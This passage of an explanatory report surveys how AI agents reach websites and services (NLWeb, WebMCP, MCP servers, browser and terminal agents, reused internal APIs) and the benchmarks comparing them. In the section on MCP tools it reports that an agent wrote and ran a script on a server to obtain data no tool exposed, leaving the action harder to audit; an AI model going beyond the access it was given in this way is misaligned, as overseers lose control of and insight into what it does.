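Suppose an agent asks the repair shop, "How much is it to fix a rubbing brake?" NLWeb searches a database of the shop's schema.org records, and a language model rates how well each candidate answers the question. If the agent follows up with "And a gear adjustment?", the model first uses the earlier question to rewrite this as a complete one. In the basic mode, NLWeb returns a ranked list of results, each with a name, a link and the schema.org record. The agent therefore receives "25" labelled as a price in euros and doesn't have to pick it out of a sentence. The site can also have the model write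 a summary or a full answer, though that gives the model more chances to make errors.

NLWeb can't supply facts that are missing from a site's records. If the shop has never recorded that it refuses cracked frames, an agent that asks about a cracked frame may get the price of a full service. The site also has to run a search and pay for the model each time an agent asks a question. An NLWeb site also works as an MCP server that offers the question function as a tool, but an agent can't book a brake repair through that function.

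### Functions inside the page: WebMCP

WebMCP, a proposal from engineers at Google and Microsoft, lets a web page offer tools to an agent working in the same browser. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site, explains that a website using WebMCP declares what an element is for, so the agent doesn't have to guess from its appearance. WebMCP's tools have the same parts as MCP's, but the two otherwise have little in common. WebMCP defines how a page registers tools with the browser and leaves out MCP's system of messages between clients and servers.

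A developer can create a tool in two ways. If the page already has a suitable form, such as the repair shop's booking form, the developer can add a tool name and description to the form's HTML. The browser then builds the input schema from the form's fields. Agents and customers use the same form, so when the shop adds a fifth type of repair, the tool's inputs change too.

Many things people do on web pages don't involve a form. For these, the developer registers a JavaScript function. The repair shop's page might have a calendar that customers can filter:

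```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "filter_slots",
  description: "Show only the free repair slots before a given date.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { before: { type: "string", format: "date" } },
    required: ["before"]
  },
  async execute({ before }) {
    const slots = calendar.showBefore(before); // the page's own code
    return { content: [{ type: "text", text: JSON.stringify(slots) }] };
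  }
});
```

When the customer opens the page, this code adds `filter_slots` to the browser's list of tools. Her agent gets the list from the browser and asks it to call `filter_slots` with a date. The browser runs the `execute` function, the calendar on her screen changes, and the agent receives the remaining slots as text. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstrates a similar booking widget, where WebMCP lets the agent choose from three tools instead of having to interpret more than 40 page elements.

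The function runs inside the page, with the customer's existing login. The shop doesn't have to reproduce her account on a separate server, and she can watch what the agent does. For sensitive steps such as payment, the developer can have the page ask for her confirmation.

This is also why WebMCP needs an open page. The tool is part of the page's code and disappears when the tab closes. There is no directory of tools, so an agent has to visit a site to learn whether it offers any. To compare prices at 20 repair shops, it would have to load 20 pages, whereas an agent with MCP connections to the shops could call their servers directly. A person doesn't necessarily have to be present. Chrome for Developers describes WebMCP as mainly for browsing with a person involved, but says tools may also run in a "headless" browser, one without a visible window. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer on the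 project, said in August 2026 that the interface can't verify whether a human is controlling the browser. His remark appears in *Incubation* (2026), the record of a review by the Technical Architecture Group (TAG) of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards.

### Where WebMCP stands

WebMCP is still a draft. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) pointed out in September that a W3C community group publishes it and that it is not on the consortium's formal standards track. Chrome has offered it since version 149 through an origin trial, a temporary programme that lets registered sites use an experimental feature with real visitors. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) planned to end the trial with version 156 and estimated a full release in version 157. Chrome 156 came out in October, according to web.dev's *New to the web platform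 in October* (2026).

*WebMCP*, an unofficial guide that last checked the project's status page on 5 November 2026, still listed Chrome and Microsoft Edge as running trials. Microsoft's own *WebMCP* page gave 17 November as the Edge trial's expiry date. The guide also listed ChatGPT's desktop app as supporting WebMCP and the Brave browser as experimenting with it in its assistant, Leo. Meta planned support for its Ray-Ban Display glasses, switched off by default. In May, Google's *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (Chrome for Developers, 2026) had announced that Gemini in Chrome would "soon" support the tools. Shopify has put WebMCP into many of its customers' online stores, where agents can search the catalogue, read store policies and manage orders.

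The developers of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, stated their opposition to the proposal in June 2026. Grigsby (2026) reported their position with approval in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*. The developers argue that if an agent can't tell what a button does, the page's HTML is deficient, and that correcting it would also help people who use screen readers. They argue that a second description in JavaScript would help only agents, and wouldn't make them reliable, because they would still choose tools from descriptions in ordinary language. The WebKit team also quotes the specification, in a passage reproduced in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, as offering "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior".

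WebMCP's supporters reply that better HTML would help an agent understand each button, but the agent would still have to operate the page one click at a time, which is slower and costs more. Yoav Weiss, who works on the Shopify deployment, adds that nobody could define in advance an HTML element for every action a site might offer. Developers seem to agree with him. In the W3C TAG record, Farolino reported on 6 August that pages in the Chrome trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and form-based tools about 20,000 times. Minutes from a meeting three days earlier mention a couple of million form registrations, so the form-based figure is uncertain, but JavaScript is far ahead in either case.

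The architecture group published interim comments on 26 October, before reaching a final position. It acknowledged that agents browsing today's web can be slow and error-prone, and that WebMCP addresses this. But it worried that people and screen readers might be unable to reach some functions, and that a "web for agents" might emerge whose sites people can no longer use in the ordinary way. Some members wanted the form route fully worked out first. That would keep the agent's description closest to what people see, though by Weiss's argument it would leave out much of what Shopify's agents already do. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was still discussing changes with WebMCP's developers. WebDX's *document.modelContext*, an entry in a catalogue of web features, rates WebMCP as very unlikely to become available in all major browsers in its current form.

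### The Agentic Web Interface

WebMCP adds tools to pages designed for people. Lù and colleagues at McGill University and the AI institute Mila had argued in 2025 for going further and designing a separate interface for agents from the start. They call it an Agentic Web Interface and offered no prototype because they thought researchers, website developers and users should design it together.

"Build the Web for Agents, Not Agents for the Web" proposes six principles for designing web interfaces for agents. The interface should be standardised, so that the same action works the same way on every site. It should be human-centric, so that a person can pause the agent and change the task halfway through. It should be safe, with defences against both malicious agents and malicious content. It should give agents little more than the information a task requires, for example a small version of a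 photograph instead of the full-size one. The last two principles are that the interface should be cheap to host and easy for developers to build and maintain.

Some of their suggestions address problems that WebMCP mostly leaves to the site or the agent. A site could queue agents and admit only a certain number at a time, so that pages don't slow down for human visitors. It could also give an agent different rights from the person it works for. A customer's agent might be able to book a repair but not see her card number, and it would need her explicit approval to delete her account. A WebMCP tool runs with the customer's own login, so the developer has to build any such limits into the tools.

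The paper also explains why MCP alone would not be enough. An agent that has received a list of shoes and wants it sorted by price may have to request the whole list again, because the server keeps no record of sending it. This objection is weaker than it was, because an MCP server can now give the list a reference number, and a WebMCP tool can sort the list already on the page.

Their point about standardisation still holds. MCP gives every tool definition the same format but lets each developer choose the tools and their inputs. In the paper's example, a tool that fetches a file from GitHub takes the file's `owner` and `repo`, while the equivalent GitLab tool takes a `project_id`, so an agent has to read both definitions. If every site used the same definition, an agent could learn the action once, but people would first have to agree on the list of actions. Weiss's objection to richer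 HTML applies here too. Searching and sorting look like good candidates for a common standard, but the repair shop would still have to explain in its own words that it refuses cracked frames.

### From publication to use

A site can publish a description that no agent finds. Linehan also looked at requests for llms.txt files that didn't exist. AI tools made none of them, and 98% came from people, presumably marketers checking on competitors. She concluded that AI tools fetch the file when a link, an index or a user directs them to it, but don't look for it unprompted. Howard's 2026 revision tries to fix this by adding a standard link from each page to the llms.txt file that covers it. The link will help only if developers program their agents to follow it.

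Their decisions can have a large effect. Wix generates an llms.txt file for every site it hosts, and Shopify has added WebMCP tools to many stores, so millions of small businesses don't need to do anything themselves. If one widely used assistant began checking for llms.txt by default, it could start reading hundreds of thousands of these files without any change to the sites. A page registers its WebMCP tools every time it loads in a supporting browser, so 172 million registrations could come from a modest number of busy stores, and the figure doesn't measure how often agents called the tools.

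Descriptions that nobody uses also tend to go wrong unnoticed, because nobody runs into the errors and complains. One of the sites that Common Crawl checked has a section in its llms.txt file, dated June 2026, on which crawlers its `robots.txt` allows. The section lists Common Crawl's crawler as blocked, but when Common Crawl's staff looked in August, `robots.txt` allowed it.

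## How much purpose-built interfaces help, and how agents manage without them

The owner of the bicycle repair shop could also do nothing and leave customers' agents to click through her booking form. The value of an MCP server or a WebMCP tool is therefore how much better agents do with it than without it. Such an interface can help agents succeed more often, lower the cost of each task or shorten the wait, but improving one of these doesn't guarantee improving the others.

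### Four ways into the same shops

In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) of the University of Mannheim measured agents' success, cost and time on 91 shopping tasks. They built four simulated online shops with 4,421 real product offers, mostly computer parts and other electronics. In some tasks, the agent had to find an exact product, such as a certain processor. In others, it had to meet a vague request, such as compact keyboards for someone who works remotely on a laptop. It also had to find the cheapest offer, fill a basket or pay in some tasks. The agents used GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

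Each model used four kinds of access. The HTML agent used the shops' ordinary pages, reading the accessibility tree, clicking links and filling in forms. The MCP agent called search, basket and checkout functions, which each shop had defined in its own way. The NLWeb agent asked the shops questions in ordinary language, received answers in a shared format, and bought through MCP tools. The fourth agent used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up relevant text before it answers. It searched an index of the shops' pages and never visited the shops themselves. A search engine had built the index beforehand by crawling the pages and removing the menus and layout code.

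The researchers scored each answer with a measure called F1. It combines precision P, the share of the returned products that are right, with recall R, the share of the right products that the agent returned:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose four offers fit the request and the agent returns five, of which three are right. Then P is 3/5, R is 3/4, and F1 is 0.67, the same as the HTML agent's average. The table also gives the share of tasks that each agent completed exactly, with nothing missing or extra. All figures are averages over the four models.

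| Access | Completed exactly | F1 | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 57% | 0.67 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| RAG | 68% | 0.77 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |

The HTML agent took between 4.7 and 5.8 times as long as the others. It cost about five times as much as RAG or NLWeb and nearly twice as much as MCP. It used 5.2 times as many tokens as RAG, 3.4 times as many as NLWeb and 1.7 times as many as MCP. The differences in success were much smaller. The other agents' F1 scores were 12% to 15% higher, and the share of tasks they completed exactly was 5 to 11 percentage points higher. The other agents were faster and cheaper mostly because they skipped navigation. The HTML agent needed 23 steps for an average task, reading a page at each step. The MCP and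 NLWeb agents sent four to six search queries, and searching every shop once took four.

The MCP agent outperformed the HTML agent mainly on clearly specified tasks. It scored 0.90 on searches for exact products and 0.92 on baskets and purchases, while the HTML agent scored 0.77 on both. The MCP agent was barely ahead on finding the cheapest offer, and it did no better than the HTML agent on vague requests, scoring 0.59 against 0.63. With GPT-5, the strongest of the four models overall, the HTML agent led on vague requests by 0.78 to 0.65. This may be because an agent browsing a shop comes across products it didn't search for, which helps when the request doesn't specify exactly what to find.

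Steiner and colleagues also examined the mistakes that two of the models made with RAG, MCP and NLWeb. Most of the wrong products were near misses, such as a kit of memory modules instead of a single module of the same capacity, or a full-sized keyboard instead of a compact one. Checkout seldom went wrong. The interfaces made it easier to search and pay, but the agent still had to judge which product fitted the request.

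The RAG agent had the best average score, even though it read ordinary pages that the shops had not adapted for agents. A third party's search index helped as much as the shops' own interfaces for finding products. For buying, though, the researchers gave the RAG agent ready-made basket and checkout functions, which a real shop would have to supply. The HTML agent had no such functions and bought products by clicking. It completed all 15 purchase tasks with GPT-4.1 but only 10 with GPT-5.

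The test probably overstates how much the interfaces helped. The RAG, MCP and NLWeb agents all used a search method that matches products by meaning, while the HTML agent had to use the shops' free-text search boxes. Some of the HTML agent's weaker performance may come from poorer search, which a shop owner could improve for human customers too.

### Interfaces that sites build and interfaces that AI writes

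Researchers were comparing APIs with browsing before Anthropic released MCP. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on WebArena, a benchmark made of working copies of websites, including an online shop, a map, a forum modelled on Reddit and the code-hosting service GitLab. An agent that only browsed completed 14.8% of the tasks, one that only called APIs completed 29.2%, and one that could do both completed 38.9%.

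One task was to count the changes a certain user had made to a software project. The browsing agent logged in, found the project, opened the list of changes and scrolled. Other people's changes filled the top of the list, and the agent ran out of steps after 15 and answered zero. The API agent requested the whole list and counted the matching entries with three lines of code.

The benefit depended on the quality of the API. The API agent did better on GitLab, which offered 988 well-documented requests, than on the forum, which offered 31 undocumented ones. The researchers had to create some of the forum's missing requests themselves.

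Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, repeated the WebArena comparison with five newer models and the same collection of APIs. Every model improved:

| Model | Browser only | Browser and site-built APIs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5% | 49.9% | 13.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2% | 42.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.3% | 38.9% | 19.6 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6% | 31.2% | 14.6 |
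| GPT-5 nano | 10.1% | 22.5% | 12.4 |

On a companion benchmark whose tasks depend more on images, the gains were smaller, and GPT-5 rose only from 32.0% to 35.4%.

A website owner's work on an interface for agents would matter less if an AI model could build an equally good one from the outside. Lou and colleagues tested this with two systems, SkillWeaver and WALT. In both, a model explores a website, finds sequences of clicks and typing that work, and packages them as tools for later use. These tools mostly helped models weaker than the one that had written them. With WALT tools written by GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano gained 4.2 points on WebArena, GPT-5 mini stayed about level, and GPT-5 lost 2.0 points. The researchers also had GPT-5 write tools, trying each system on a different site. GPT-5 gained only about one point on each site from using its own tools, while GPT-5 nano gained 8 points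 on one site and 12 on the other.

This makes sense because such a tool replays steps on the page that a strong model could have worked out for itself, and it fails when the page is not in the expected state. Many of SkillWeaver's tools were so specialised that no agent ever called them. A site-built API, by contrast, reaches the service behind the page and can return the full list of changes without any scrolling. The finding therefore concerns tools that an AI makes from outside a site. It doesn't apply to a server that the site's own developers write with an AI's help, because that server has access to the back end.

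The Mannheim interfaces saved tokens in nearly every comparison, but in the WebArena tests all three kinds of tools generally increased token use. The site-built APIs increased it most and also added steps. Each site had 437 of them on average, and the agent had to search through them, choose one and check how it worked. The Mannheim shops offered only a few functions each.

The choice of browsing agent mattered about as much as the APIs did. The WALT agent, which sees screenshots of the page as well as its code, completed 52.9% of WebArena tasks using GPT-5 and no tools. GPT-5 completed a slightly smaller share in Song and colleagues' agent, which had all the site-built APIs but normally works without screenshots. The two sets of tasks differed a little, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better browsing can make up for a missing API, at least when the task can be done through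 the page.

### When MCP tools do worse than a browser

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, found that agents with MCP tools can do much worse than agents with only a browser. The researchers work at ServiceNow, which sells software for managing companies' IT support. They tested the agents on 729 office tasks, such as ordering a tablet from a company catalogue, using copies of ServiceNow's software, GitLab and the business-management program ERPNext.

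One agent used MCP servers for these systems, and another operated the web pages in a browser. A third had a terminal, a text window for typing commands, and wrote its own requests to each system's API. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed and the cost per task for the browser and terminal agents.

| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Terminal | Browser cost | Terminal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
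| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 79.9% | 78.7% | $3.97 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8% | 73.4% | 73.5% | $0.43 | $0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.2% | 72.7% | $3.29 | $0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 68.9% | 77.5% | $0.69 | $0.09 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 31.9% | 34.8% | 54.5% | $0.21 | $0.06 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.4% | 25.0% | 46.1% | $0.20 | $0.04 |

The MCP agents failed mainly because they lacked the right tools. Bechard and colleagues used popular open-source MCP servers unchanged. The ServiceNow server offered 83 tools but lacked ones for tasks such as ordering from the catalogue or reading a chart, which made 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks impossible. The ERPNext server had only seven tools, but they worked on any type of record, and the MCP agents came closest to the others on ERPNext. Some tools also exposed only a few of the fields that the API accepts. Even on the 444 tasks that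 were possible for all three agents, the MCP agents completed 52% to 60% with the four larger models, while the browser agents completed 70% to 79%.

To check whether narrow tools were to blame, the researchers gave an agent a single general tool that could send any request to the system's API. With it, Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.5% of all the tasks at $0.15 each, and Opus 4.6 completed 79.2% at $0.25 each. The browser agent succeeded about as often, but cost 22 times as much with Sonnet and 16 times as much with Opus. The obstacle was that the designers of the narrow tools had decided in advance what agents would want to do, and had left out most of it. MCP's message format wasn't to blame, since an MCP server could offer the same general tool.

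Leaving out a tool did not reliably keep an agent away from the data. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the MCP agent created and ran a script on the server to get information that no tool exposed. The researchers note that the narrower interface hadn't prevented the action, only made it harder to audit.

The terminal agent needed no interface designed for AI. It used APIs that the software's makers had built for ordinary programs, often years earlier. Those APIs still count as help from the owners, but none of them had to do anything new for agents. The agent also needed little explanation. Giving it the official documentation changed its success rate from 72.7% to 71.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 78.7% to 79.2% with Opus 4.6, and both changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. Documentation helped Sonnet on ERPNext and hurt it on ServiceNow, where the agent spent much of its effort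 reading. The models' training data may already have covered these systems, so these results are little guide to how agents would do on a private system that no model has seen.

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.6 worked through the tasks in order and could write its own documentation by saving notes for later tasks. Its success rose by 3.4 points on ServiceNow and 5.3 on ERPNext, and its cost per ServiceNow task fell from $0.78 to $0.44. Most of the notes described pitfalls the agent had encountered, such as an ERPNext setting called `so_required` that does the opposite of what its name suggests. An employee would soon learn this but might never write it down. On GitLab, which was already familiar to the model, the agent saved only two files of notes and gained little.

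Some jobs still worked better in the browser. ServiceNow lets an administrator act temporarily as another user, which takes two clicks on the page. The terminal agent sent what looked like the right request and got a success response, but nothing changed, because the feature depends on information held in the browser session. With Opus 4.6, an agent that had both a terminal and a browser did best on ServiceNow, completing 83.0% of the tasks. With Sonnet 4.6, it did no better than the terminal-only agent and cost far more, because it kept using the browser for jobs that the API handled more cheaply.

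### Operating the screen as a person does

Many programs have no API that outsiders can use, but an agent can still operate them from screenshots. This works for desktop software as well as websites, and the owner doesn't have to do anything.

The best-known test of this ability is OSWorld, which sets agents tasks in ordinary desktop software. It first came out in April 2024, and XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a corrected version. Human experts score 72.4%, according to the news site gentic.news. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 78.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 85.0%, according to a comparison in R&D World (2026). In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, listed Fable 5 at 86.0%, working from the screen alone, without the accessibility tree and without writing code. The best system of any kind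 scored 90.2%.

The benchmark's makers have since released a harder version, OSWorld 2.0. Scores on it rose quickly:

- GPT-5.5 had 46.7% in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), a list whose official entries date from June or earlier.
- GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, on the subset of tasks that work without an internet connection.
- Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% in November on the equivalent subset of a further revision, OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 79.5% on the same test.

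These figures come from different versions and settings, so part of the rise does not reflect progress. For example, GPT-6 Astra scores 7 points higher in Anthropic's table than in OpenAI's.

They are also partial scores, which give credit for the parts of a task that an agent gets right. This can make an agent look more useful than it is. If it books the right repair on the right day but enters the wrong phone number, it has done most of the task, but the shop can't reach the customer. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), a page that tracks results for which every checkpoint must pass, listed Claude Fable 5.1 first in September with 41.7%. Only two models had a published strict score, both from Anthropic, so the page is a weak basis for ranking models. It does show that an agent with a high partial score may still get something wrong in more than half of long tasks.

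Agents have also become faster. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, down from about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch that it could fill out forms and navigate web pages "often at superhuman speed", as Fortune (2026) reported, though that may hold only for short tasks such as filling out a single form.

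Live websites are messier than the copies used in benchmarks, and running agents on them can be expensive. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, from the developers of a widely used open-source library for browser agents, describes 100 tasks on real sites, with pop-up elements, PDFs and downloads. Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of them, 12 percentage points more than the next model. This cost $580.87, or $7.26 per completed task.

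### Reusing the requests a page already sends

An agent can sometimes bypass both the screen and the official API. When a weather site shows a town's forecast, the page usually requests the temperatures from the site's server, receives them as structured data, and turns them into pictures and text. Most modern sites have internal APIs like this, which the owners built for their own pages and never documented for outsiders. A program that has recorded the page's request can send it again and get the temperatures without loading the page.

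*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, a product that does this systematically. It watches the traffic while an agent browses, works out which requests fetched useful data, and adds a description of them to a shared index. Other agents can use the index instead of repeating the discovery. Passwords and other credentials stay on each user's machine. The researchers tested Unbrowse on 94 websites with simple questions, such as the current weather in a city or the number of stars a GitHub project has. With the request already stored, Unbrowse took 950 milliseconds to answer on average, 3.6 times as fast as an automated browser, which took 3,404.

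Finding the request is slow the first time. On 20 websites that were new to Unbrowse, the first answer took 12.4 seconds on average, about 9 seconds longer than using the browser. Each later use saves about 2.5 seconds, so it takes roughly four uses to make up the extra time. Two of the 20 sites had no usable internal API.

Lewis Tham works for the company behind Unbrowse, which charges for searching the index and installing entries from it, so he has an interest in the result. The test also favoured the product. All 94 sites were already in the index, the tasks only read information, and the researchers left out sites that block everything except browsers. On sites with strong protection against bots, the typical speed-up was 2.1 times, compared with 6.8 times on unprotected ones. One part of the setup put Unbrowse at a disadvantage, because the browser followed a prepared script, while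 a real browsing agent would have needed extra time for a model to read each page and decide what to do.

Tham and colleagues acknowledge that using the internal APIs of sites that haven't opted in is a legal grey area, and their software did not yet check `robots.txt`. A site's owner can also change an internal API at any time without warning, and stored requests then stop working until someone rediscovers them. So this method gives agents some of the speed of a purpose-built interface, but not the reliability. It also means that owners don't fully control how legible their sites are to agents, because once a site works for people, others can describe it to agents without the owner's involvement.

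### What stronger models change

The advantage in success rate seems to shrink as models improve. In the ServiceNow researchers' test, the terminal agent beat the browser agent by about 20 points with the two small models, Gemma and Qwen. It led by 8.6 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two agents were within about a point of each other with the other three large models. Strong models mostly don't get lost on web pages the way weak ones do. The Mannheim results for vague requests fit this pattern, since GPT-5 did better with ordinary pages than with MCP.

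The WebArena results fit it less well. GPT-5 gained 13.4 points from the site-built APIs, slightly more than GPT-5 nano did. But the browsing agent in that comparison was weak, as WALT's much higher score without tools shows. None of these comparisons includes the models of late 2026, which operate screens far better than GPT-5 or Opus 4.6 could. For tasks that a person can do through a web page, a purpose-built interface probably raises the newer models' success rates by less than it did in these studies, although a good interface would still help with jobs like counting thousands of entries.

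Costs have not converged in the same way. Among the four large models in the ServiceNow test, the browser agent cost between 2 and 8 times as much as the terminal agent, even where the two succeeded equally often. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 for Fable 5.1, but a lower token price reduces both agents' costs by the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change. A better model makes fewer mistakes, which lowers the browser agent's costs, but the agent still has to look at the page again after each action, whereas an agent using an API might need only two requests for a whole booking.

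A customer booking one repair will hardly notice whether it costs her assistant 15 cents or three dollars, but a company that runs 10,000 office tasks a day would. At Sonnet 4.6's prices in the ServiceNow test, those tasks would cost the company $1,500 a day with the general API tool and $32,900 with the browser. Purpose-built interfaces therefore matter less for whether an agent can use a service at all than for how often using it is worth the cost.

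Workarounds for a missing interface give an agent access only to what some person can already access. An agent that uses the screen sees only what its account is allowed to see, and one that reuses a page's requests needs valid credentials if the page required them. Neither method would get an outsider's agent into a shipping line's internal booking records. But if a clerk with a login to those records runs an agent on her own computer, it can read and act on them, even if the company has written no documentation for AI.

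## What has been opened to agents so far

Many companies have published tools for agents, although agents can often manage without purpose-built interfaces. Independent developers have written far more of these tools, often for services they don't own. Nobody keeps a complete list, and published counts of MCP servers range from about 1,400 to more than 124,000 because they include different things.

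Bloomberry (2026), a site that collects data on companies' use of technology, counted only servers that companies run for outsiders. It checked 2 million companies for a web address of the form `mcp.company.com` and found 1,412 by February 2026, up from 425 in August 2025. This method misses servers at other addresses. It also found 151,000 addresses of the form `api.company.com`, more than a hundred times as many.

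At the other extreme, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) collected listings from 17 MCP marketplaces, the websites where people look for servers to install. Removing duplicates and empty projects left 124,267 servers, and a program that searched their source code found 1,328,233 tools. Anyone can publish a server, so these totals include hobby projects as well as commercial ones.

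The size of the MCP project's official registry falls between these figures and is growing fast. Haseeb Mohammed Afsar, an independent researcher, copied the whole registry twice and found 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, an increase of about 195 a day (Afsar, 2026, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*).

Growth has not been steady, though. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, examined 33,319 MCP projects on GitHub that had at least three stars from other users, three contributors or 50 recorded changes. The monthly number of new projects surged in the spring of 2025, levelled off, surged again in early 2026 to a peak of 4,026 in March, and then fell. Part of that fall is probably an artefact, because the newest projects had had little time to meet the criteria.

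### How many of the servers work

A listing in a registry doesn't mean an agent can use the server. To find out how many work, Afsar drew 400 at random from the 7,258 active servers that users install on their own machines from npm, a directory of JavaScript packages. A test program launched each server once, without a password or any attempt at repair.

Of the 400 servers, 195 (48.8%) started and answered, 150 (37.5%) failed to start, 53 (13.3%) required credentials, and two were no longer available as packages. The 53 may work for someone with an account, so the share of servers that don't work is closer to 40% than 50%. Even that may be slightly high, because each server was tried only once and a temporary fault counted as a failure.

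The sample covers less than a third of the registry. It leaves out servers that run remotely, on the internet, which now make up about half of the entries. Those servers may not last any longer. Afsar cites a security audit by Padilla in which 41.6% of the confirmed internet-facing servers disappeared between two measurements three days apart.

The servers that did start offered 2,766 tools, all with valid input schemas. But 58.8% of the tools had none of the safety labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Developers labelled either all of a server's tools or none of them, with 72 servers fully labelled and 122 unlabelled. Without labels, the host has less information for deciding whether to ask the user before running a tool.

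Well-known servers did better. When Afsar ran the same test on 24 hand-picked ones, 16 started, and only 41.5% of their tools lacked labels. Studies that sample popular servers will therefore make the rest look better than they are.

### What the tools are for

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), by Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gives the most detailed account of what agents can do with these tools. Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned an MCP server and had at least one star, then added listings from the Smithery marketplace, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove documentation and unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

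The same model sorted the tools by field of work, using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model's choice of field 78% of the time. Stein also had download figures for 3,854 of the servers.

| Field of work | Share of tools | Share of server downloads |
|---|---|---|
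| Software development and other IT | 67% | 90% |
| Business management, finance and customer service | 18% | 5% |
| Scientific research and technical analysis | 5% | 3% |
| Art and culture | 3% | under 1% |
| Education, staff and training | 1% | under 1% |
| Industry, logistics, health care, public safety, regulation and sustainability | 5% | 1% |

Download counts probably exaggerate the dominance of software, because programmers install packages, whereas an office worker who connects a ready-made service to a chatbot downloads nothing. But IT tools still accounted for about 80% of use in the first eight months of 2025 on Smithery, whose figures include remote servers.

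Tang and colleagues put only 15% of tools under software development, a very different figure from Stein's, and concluded that MCP has spread beyond it. Most of the disagreement seems to come from how the two studies define their categories. Stein's largest field covers the design and maintenance of any IT system, whereas Tang and colleagues have separate categories for infrastructure (another 11.3% of their tools), data, security, the web and artificial intelligence. A tool that queries a company's database would probably count as IT in Stein's study and as data in theirs. Their sample is also several times larger and drawn from more places, so some of the spread into other fields may be real.

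Many of the tools do the same job. Tang and colleagues found 18 that send email through Gmail, written by different developers in several programming languages. The 953,172 tools they could sort by function covered 58,915 functions, an average of about 16 tools each. The number of tools can therefore grow by thousands without agents gaining access to anything new.

### From reading to acting

Stein also divided the tools by their effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Action tools' share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%.

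Stein measured use by downloads, counting each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. A server with 20 action tools and 1,000 downloads therefore adds 20,000 uses, even if its users call only one tool. The figures are better evidence of what developers are equipping agents to do than of what agents have done.

Much of the rise came from general tools for operating a web browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets an agent click and type on any web page. Tools for particular programs drove the early growth, but by the end of the period the general ones were attracting the most downloads. Servers that give access to open-ended environments such as the web rose from 41% to 50% of all downloads, and 94% of those downloads were for servers that let an agent act. Among perception tools, 95% of downloads were for tools limited to one defined source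 of data.

The 65% includes browser tools, which work on websites whose owners have done nothing for agents. The rise therefore shows that developers have become more willing to let agents act, but not that owners have become more willing to let them in. On the company-run servers that Bloomberry examined, 52% of tools read data, 25% wrote it, and the rest were unclear. Even these figures over-represent careless owners, because Bloomberry could list the tools only on servers that required no login.

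To estimate how much harm the actions could do, Stein used an O*NET survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money and reputation. Most action tools belong to occupations that score near the middle of the survey's 0 to 100 scale, such as computer systems administration. But the score describes the whole occupation, and a tool may handle only a small part of the job. Medical tools, for instance, could process images but not authorise a prescription.

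Finance was the main exception, with many more action tools than one would expect in such a high-stakes field. The number of public servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency, where transfers are hard to reverse. Stein also found tools for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones, but few official servers for high-stakes work outside finance.

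### Existing functions in a new format

Companies had opened many of these functions to ordinary programs long before agents arrived. In *From REST to MCP*, Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025) studied 116 official servers from a catalogue that Anthropic maintained, and traced each tool's code to the first outside service it contacted. In 76.3% of the servers they could analyse, every tool led to the vendor's existing web API, and in another 12.3% some tools did. Of the servers that relied on the API entirely, 92% did little more than pass requests along. GitHub's tool for searching projects, for example, takes almost the same inputs as the API request behind it.

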